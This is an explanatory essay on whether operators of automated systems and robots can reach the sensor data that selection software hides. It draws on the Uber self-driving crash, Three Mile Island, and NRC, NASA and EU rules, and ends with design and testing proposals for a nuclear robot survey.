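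| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore did not identify that she was walking across the road, although the sensors had been tracking her for more than four seconds.

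The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such cases, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The company worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when this delay began. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, as it began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour.

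An alert at 1.2 seconds would still have left the operator very little time to react. The software could have given a more useful alert earlier, when it kept switching between "vehicle" and "unknown object". It could not yet predict a collision, but the switching was a sign that it had not reliably identified what was ahead. The operator's tablet showed only the route and the car's movement, not these changes. An alert for every uncertain classification might have produced many false alarms, but the software could have limited alerts to objects on the road ahead that it had repeatedly reclassified.

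The operator could also have seen the woman without help from the software. The NTSB found that the street lighting was good enough and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up only one second before it. A television programme was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety management, including its weak oversight of operators, as a contributing factor.

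They also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Several months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so there was no second person who might have noticed the woman. It is less certain how strongly automation makes people look away from the road in general. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, although some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

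The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, which might have saved the woman, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car would have avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

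Uber changed its radar frequencies after the crash so that Volvo's system could stay on. It also changed its own software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake in an emergency without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, compared with 45 at the time of the crash.

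## Why must operators be able to reach all the information, and what does that take?

The operator of Uber's test car had less than six seconds to react, so a menu of raw data would not have helped her. Many robot operators have more time. Someone supervising a slow survey of a nuclear building can usually stop a robot and spend a minute checking a strange reading, as long as the system has stored the reading and they can open it.

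For this reason, a common design requirement is that the system may choose what to show first, but the operator must be able to call up the rest. The system may therefore prioritise and suppress items, and aggregate readings if it keeps the originals. It must not filter, except perhaps to replace exact duplicates with a count.

A system can easily meet this requirement in name only, so its terms must be defined carefully. "The rest" must include raw readings as well as the maps and scores that software makes from them. "The operator" means the person on duty, not an engineer who downloads the logs a week later. The data must also arrive soon enough to affect the operator's decision.

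### Why a good selection is not enough

Selection software makes mistakes, and operators can correct some of them if they can reach the information it left out. Suppose the display leaves out a gamma reading just below the alert threshold, and an hour later the operator finds contamination on a robot's wheels. If the system kept the reading, the operator can look back along the robot's path and find the room where the wheels were contaminated. Otherwise, a robot has to survey the rooms again.

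Operators also know things that the software does not, such as a colleague's warning about a leaking pipe. Similarly, experts interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) said that information a robot provides as background can become urgent when circumstances change.

Another argument for access is that an operator whose employer holds them responsible for sending a robot into a room needs some way to check whether the software was right to mark the room safe. An operator who sees only a green square on a map has no grounds for accepting or rejecting it. This argument is about fairness and does not show that access makes the work safer, so it would hold even if operators' checks rarely found anything.

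Even designers who improve the software and trust it need to keep the data it hides, because nobody can find out how well it selects information without examining what it left out. The case for expecting operators to browse through all that data is weaker. If the software selects better than the operator, extra data might even do harm, since an accurate reading can mislead someone who sees it out of context. This is a good reason to display related readings together.

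### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, shows how operators can have access to information and still not get it. Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open. The reactor's cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, and part of the core melted. A light on the main panel had gone out because the valve was no longer receiving the electrical signal to open, but the operators thought it meant that the valve had closed.

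The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, found that more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. A computer printed the alarms in order, which should have helped the operators work out what had started the trouble. But the printer fell more than two and a half hours behind, and at one point it jammed and lost part of the record. When the delay was longest, the newest line described something that had happened before the stuck-open relief valve was finally shut off.

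The escaping water flowed into a drain tank, and the tank's rising pressure and temperature indicated that the valve was open. The tank's gauges worked, but they were on a panel behind the main one, so an operator at the controls had to walk round to read them.

Operators asked for the temperature of the pipe below the relief valve. It was high, but they were used to high readings because a valve had been leaking before the accident. They also expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the relief valve opened. They got the reading in time, but nothing showed them how it differed from the reading for a normal leak.

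A rule that operators must be able to call up all the data would have changed little here, because the plant recorded the alarms and had the gauges. The operators needed the alarms without the delay, the tank readings beside the controls, and the pipe temperature plotted against its usual values.

### What the rules require

The closest rules come from the US nuclear regulator, NASA and the European Union. None of them requires access to everything a machine records.

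| Rule | Force | Where it stops short of full access |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear guideline on control-room displays | Advice for the regulator's reviewers | Allows designers to filter out alarms with no operational significance |
| NASA standard for crewed spaceflight | Binding on NASA programmes, and on contractors if their contracts include it | Covers "operational and performance data", with an exemption for fast events |
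| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, applying to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Requires effective oversight, not access to every reading |
| EU Machinery Regulation, rules on supervising mobile machines | Law, applying from January 2027 | Covers what a supervisor needs to know about the machine's operation and movement |

#### Nuclear control rooms

The NRC published the first version of its control-room guideline, NUREG-0700, in 1981, after the Three Mile Island accident. Later versions distinguish between suppressed and filtered alarms. Operators should be able to retrieve suppressed alarms by a method that is not too complicated. Designers should filter out an alarm only if it has no operational significance. This condition is strict, because a designer has to show that no operator would need the alarm in any state of the plant.

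An earlier revision of the NRC's *Human System Interface Design Review Guideline* describes its contents as guidance that staff could use to review an applicant's design. An applicant may therefore propose an alternative and defend it. The guidance still matters because the people who assess the design use it. According to the NRC, the guidance added to the current revision, issued in July 2020, went through a study of users' needs, a review of research and operating experience, and peer review.

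The research behind the guideline gives only limited support for the rule on access. The Halden operators did not want software to delete alarms completely, but the experiment did not test deletion. The rule seems a sensible precaution, but it has not been proven to improve performance.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by hiding nothing. A report from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, recommends better alarm logic across the whole plant, but offers an alternative for plants that cannot afford this. Many alarms always follow a reactor shutdown, so software can learn from simulator runs and past events which ones to expect. It then highlights the unusual ones "without taking away any information from the operators".

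#### Spaceflight

NASA's (2026) human-factors standard for crewed spaceflight goes further by requiring automated and robotic systems to record their operational and performance data and make it available to both the crew and support staff on the ground. The explanation attached to the rule lists telemetry and the system's states and modes as examples, and says that past data can help people understand a current trend or diagnose a later fault.

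The rule does not apply if events move too fast for a person to intervene successfully. This is reasonable for the crew, who could not act on the data in time, but the ground staff might still need it to find out what went wrong. The phrase "operational and performance data" is also ambiguous. A robot might comply by storing its position, its mode and every fault, even if it discarded the individual laser measurements it used to judge whether a floor was safe.

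Other parts of the standard address the kinds of failure seen at Three Mile Island. The crew must have the data for a task at the workstation where they do it. They must be able to use critical data without doing sums, remembering values or repeatedly navigating through the same screens. The display must mark any value that is out of date, missing or unknown. If the information system itself fails, the crew must have another source, such as printed cards for emergency procedures.

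Few other documents contain requirements for stored data. Mavridou and colleagues collected 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 sources and sorted them into 21 types. Only six belonged to the type "robot data availability", for which they use NASA's rule as the example. They then sorted 448 requirements from other sources and found ten of this type. By comparison, 35 requirements in the first collection and 40 in the second concerned showing the robot's current status.

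These counts do not measure importance, since one requirement can cover all of a robot's data. NASA's rule fits its category neatly partly because Mavridou and colleagues started from NASA's categories. But a designer who assembles a specification from existing documents will find plenty of advice on status displays and very little on keeping the data behind them. Only one of the 164 requirements from industrial manufacturing concerned data availability.

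#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias. Other articles require the system to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months in most cases.

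None of this gives the operator a right to see every reading. An overseer may need raw data to notice a malfunction, and a developer who hid it could struggle to show that oversight was effective. But another developer could argue that a confidence score and a stop button were enough. Technical standards might settle such disputes, but most of those for high-risk systems are still in development, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. Only one, on quality management, had been published by then.

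The EU postponed these duties partly because the writing of standards was delayed. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as certain uses in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

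The same regulation clarifies that AI counts as a safety component, which is one way for it to become high-risk, only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software meant only for "user assistance" or convenience does not count. Because the developer states the intended purpose, a program that ranks sensor readings for an operator could be classified either way. If the developer describes it as a tidier display, it may escape the rules even when an operator relies on it for safety, such as to find radiation.

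#### The EU Machinery Regulation

Mobile robots are machinery, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the 2026 changes exclude machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones that reflect Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission has not yet decided how much information the requirements will entitle a robot's supervisor to see.

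The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date that IBF Solutions, which publishes guidance on machine safety, traces to a correction of the original text. The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function. HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment, notes that the supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine remotely. This information must give a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving and whether it is safely positioned, and must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that call for intervention.

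"Complete" here refers to the machine's operation and movement. A supervisor could have a complete view of where a robot was going without being able to open its gamma readings from an hour earlier. The regulation also excludes some machinery for nuclear installations, and Sellafield is outside the EU, so it might not cover the four robots in the nuclear building.

The European Union also requires that the information needed to control a machine "shall not be excessive to the extent of overloading the operator". A designer can meet this requirement and still give operators access to all the information by keeping the main display short and the log complete, because a reading that stays in the log until the operator asks for it takes up no attention.

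### Looking things up is work

Retrieving hidden data distracts operators from the task the data is meant to support. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2002) studied this problem for the NRC in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, using published research, plant visits, expert discussions and simulator studies. They call work such as finding a screen or arranging a display "interface management", to distinguish it from monitoring and controlling the plant.

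They found that operators ran the plant less well when they attended to the interface. When operators were very busy, they avoided interface work and so failed to retrieve information that could have been important. Both problems therefore get worse the more effort each retrieval takes.

When an alarm arrived every 40 seconds, the refinery professionals took an average of 19 seconds to deal with it, which left 21 seconds for anything else. Suppose a hidden reading takes ten seconds to read and understand. If the operator has to go through three menus at five seconds each to reach it, the check takes 25 seconds and the operator starts to fall behind. If one click brings up the reading within a second, the check takes 11 seconds and fits easily. At the highest alarm rate, the professionals were already falling behind, so even the quick check would have made the queue longer.

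Access is therefore least useful during an alarm flood, when the software has the most information to leave out. A designer cannot excuse a poor selection by saying that the operator could have looked up the rest. But O'Hara and colleagues give no reason to remove access. An operator who is too busy to retrieve a reading now may have time in ten minutes, but the reading must still exist then.

Vista, the software for monitoring the Shuttle's engines, reduced this work. Engineers who used the older displays had to request auxiliary screens to see trends. Vista brought up the relevant ones automatically, and engineers could still open everything else manually. Horvitz and Barry report that the combination worked well. Engineers had to search for information only when Vista's choice was wrong or incomplete.

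### When the radio link is too slow

A robot behind a shielding wall may be unable to send everything it records, in which case operators can't be guaranteed access to all of it. This problem affects video much more than other data.

Leaving out a reading such as a battery temperature saves almost no bandwidth. If the four robots send all 132 of their radiation and status readings once a second, at 20 bytes each, the total is about 21 kilobits per second, which even a poor link could often carry. The 12 cameras, at a typical 4 megabits per second each, would need 48 megabits per second, more than 2,000 times as much.

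The robot can store video it does not send. Three cameras at this rate produce about 5.4 gigabytes an hour, so a one-terabyte drive would hold more than a week of continuous recording. The operator could request a particular minute when the robot was next in range. In the meantime, each camera could send a 20-kilobyte still picture every ten seconds to help the operator decide which minute to request. These pictures would add only about 190 kilobits per second for the whole fleet.

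The requirement has to be weaker for data that is still on the robot. The operator should at least know that a recording exists, how long it would take to fetch and when the robot will overwrite it. Otherwise, a gap in the display could mean nothing happened, the link failed, or the robot has a recording nobody has looked at. NASA's rule on marking missing data would help operators distinguish these cases.

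If the robot is lost, operators cannot retrieve data stored only on it. The data most likely to explain the loss, such as the last few seconds of position, motor current and radiation readings, is small, so the robot should send it continuously instead of waiting for a request.

### Can access shift the blame without helping?

The most serious objection to giving operators access to all the information is that it may protect the designer more than the operator. After an accident, the company can point out that the crucial reading was available all along, even if its availability was of little use to the operator.

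Suppose a survey produces 10,000 items, of which 20 matter, and the display shows 200 items, including 19 of those 20. This selection is impressive because it hides 98 per cent of the data and still shows 95 per cent of what matters. The operator can open any of the 9,800 hidden items, which include the remaining important one.

If the operator opens 100 hidden items at random, the chance of finding the one that matters is 100/9,800, or about 1 per cent. At five seconds per item, opening them takes more than eight minutes. For a 50 per cent chance, the operator would have to open 4,900 items, which would take almost seven hours.

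Finding nothing important in a random check of 100 hidden items also offers little reassurance. The operator does not know that only one important item is missing, and even if almost 290 of the hidden items mattered, the check would find none of them about one time in 20.

An investigator, however, knows what went wrong, and so opens the right item immediately and sees that the operator could have done the same with one click. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for the system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

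This objection is right about random checking, and access does not make the operator a reliable safety net. Access is still useful, though, because operators with a reason to look do not search at random. Suppose a colleague's phone call makes the operator suspect room four, which has 100 hidden items. The operator can open all of them in eight minutes and is certain to find the important one if it is there. If such suspicions are right only one time in five, the operator's chance of success is 20 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for eight minutes of random checking.

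It is therefore fair to hold operators responsible if they had time to look and ignored a good reason to do so. If the software hid an item without leaving any clue, the people who designed and approved the selection are responsible.

### Making access usable

The operator first needs to know that something is hidden. A total of 9,800 hidden readings would not help them decide where to look, and they would soon stop noticing it. Counts for each robot and room are more useful, particularly if they also show change. If the display shows that room four has 100 hidden readings and that 12 of them have risen since the last visit, the operator has a reason to open that room before the others. The software does not have to decide whether the rise is dangerous, so the count can help even when the software misjudges the danger.

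One click on the count should open those 12 readings, plotted against their usual values so that a high number does not look normal merely because it is familiar. NASA's standard allows no more than one second for a requested display to appear. That would be a good target for anything already at the control station. For data still on a robot, the screen could immediately show how long the transfer will take.

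Summaries also need links to their sources, whether the summary is a coloured square on the radiation map or a sentence from a language model. Without these links, an operator who doubts a summary has to work out what to search for in the logs, which a busy person will probably not do.

Operators also find information faster when it stays in the same place, as Vista's panels did. For the four robots, the third robot's hidden readings should always open from the same place, even if the software has moved that robot to the top of a list of alerts. A ranked list can sit beside this fixed layout, giving the operator one view for urgent items and another for looking things up.

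The system should keep its logs for longer than the mission, because contamination may be discovered weeks later. The logs should also record what was on the screen at each moment, what the software had hidden and what the operator opened. This would let an investigator see the situation as the operator saw it, which would help protect the operator from unfair blame. It would also let designers count the misses and improve the selection. As with eye tracking, though, an employer could use these logs to monitor staff, so the operator should know who can read them and for what purpose.

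Finally, designers have to test access under time pressure, because nearly anyone can find a hidden reading in a quiet demonstration. In the test, the operator would supervise all four simulated robots while alerts arrived at the rate expected in a bad hour. The researchers would place an important reading among the hidden data and give a modest clue, such as a phone call about a leak. They would measure how many operators opened the reading, how long they took, and what happened to the other three robots meanwhile. Some runs should include the clue but no hidden hazard, to show how long a needless search takes and how it affects the other robots.

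If none of 20 operators opened the reading, probably fewer than 14 per cent of all such operators would open it. The software would in effect have filtered the reading out, and the designer would need to put it on the main display or make the clue harder to overlook.
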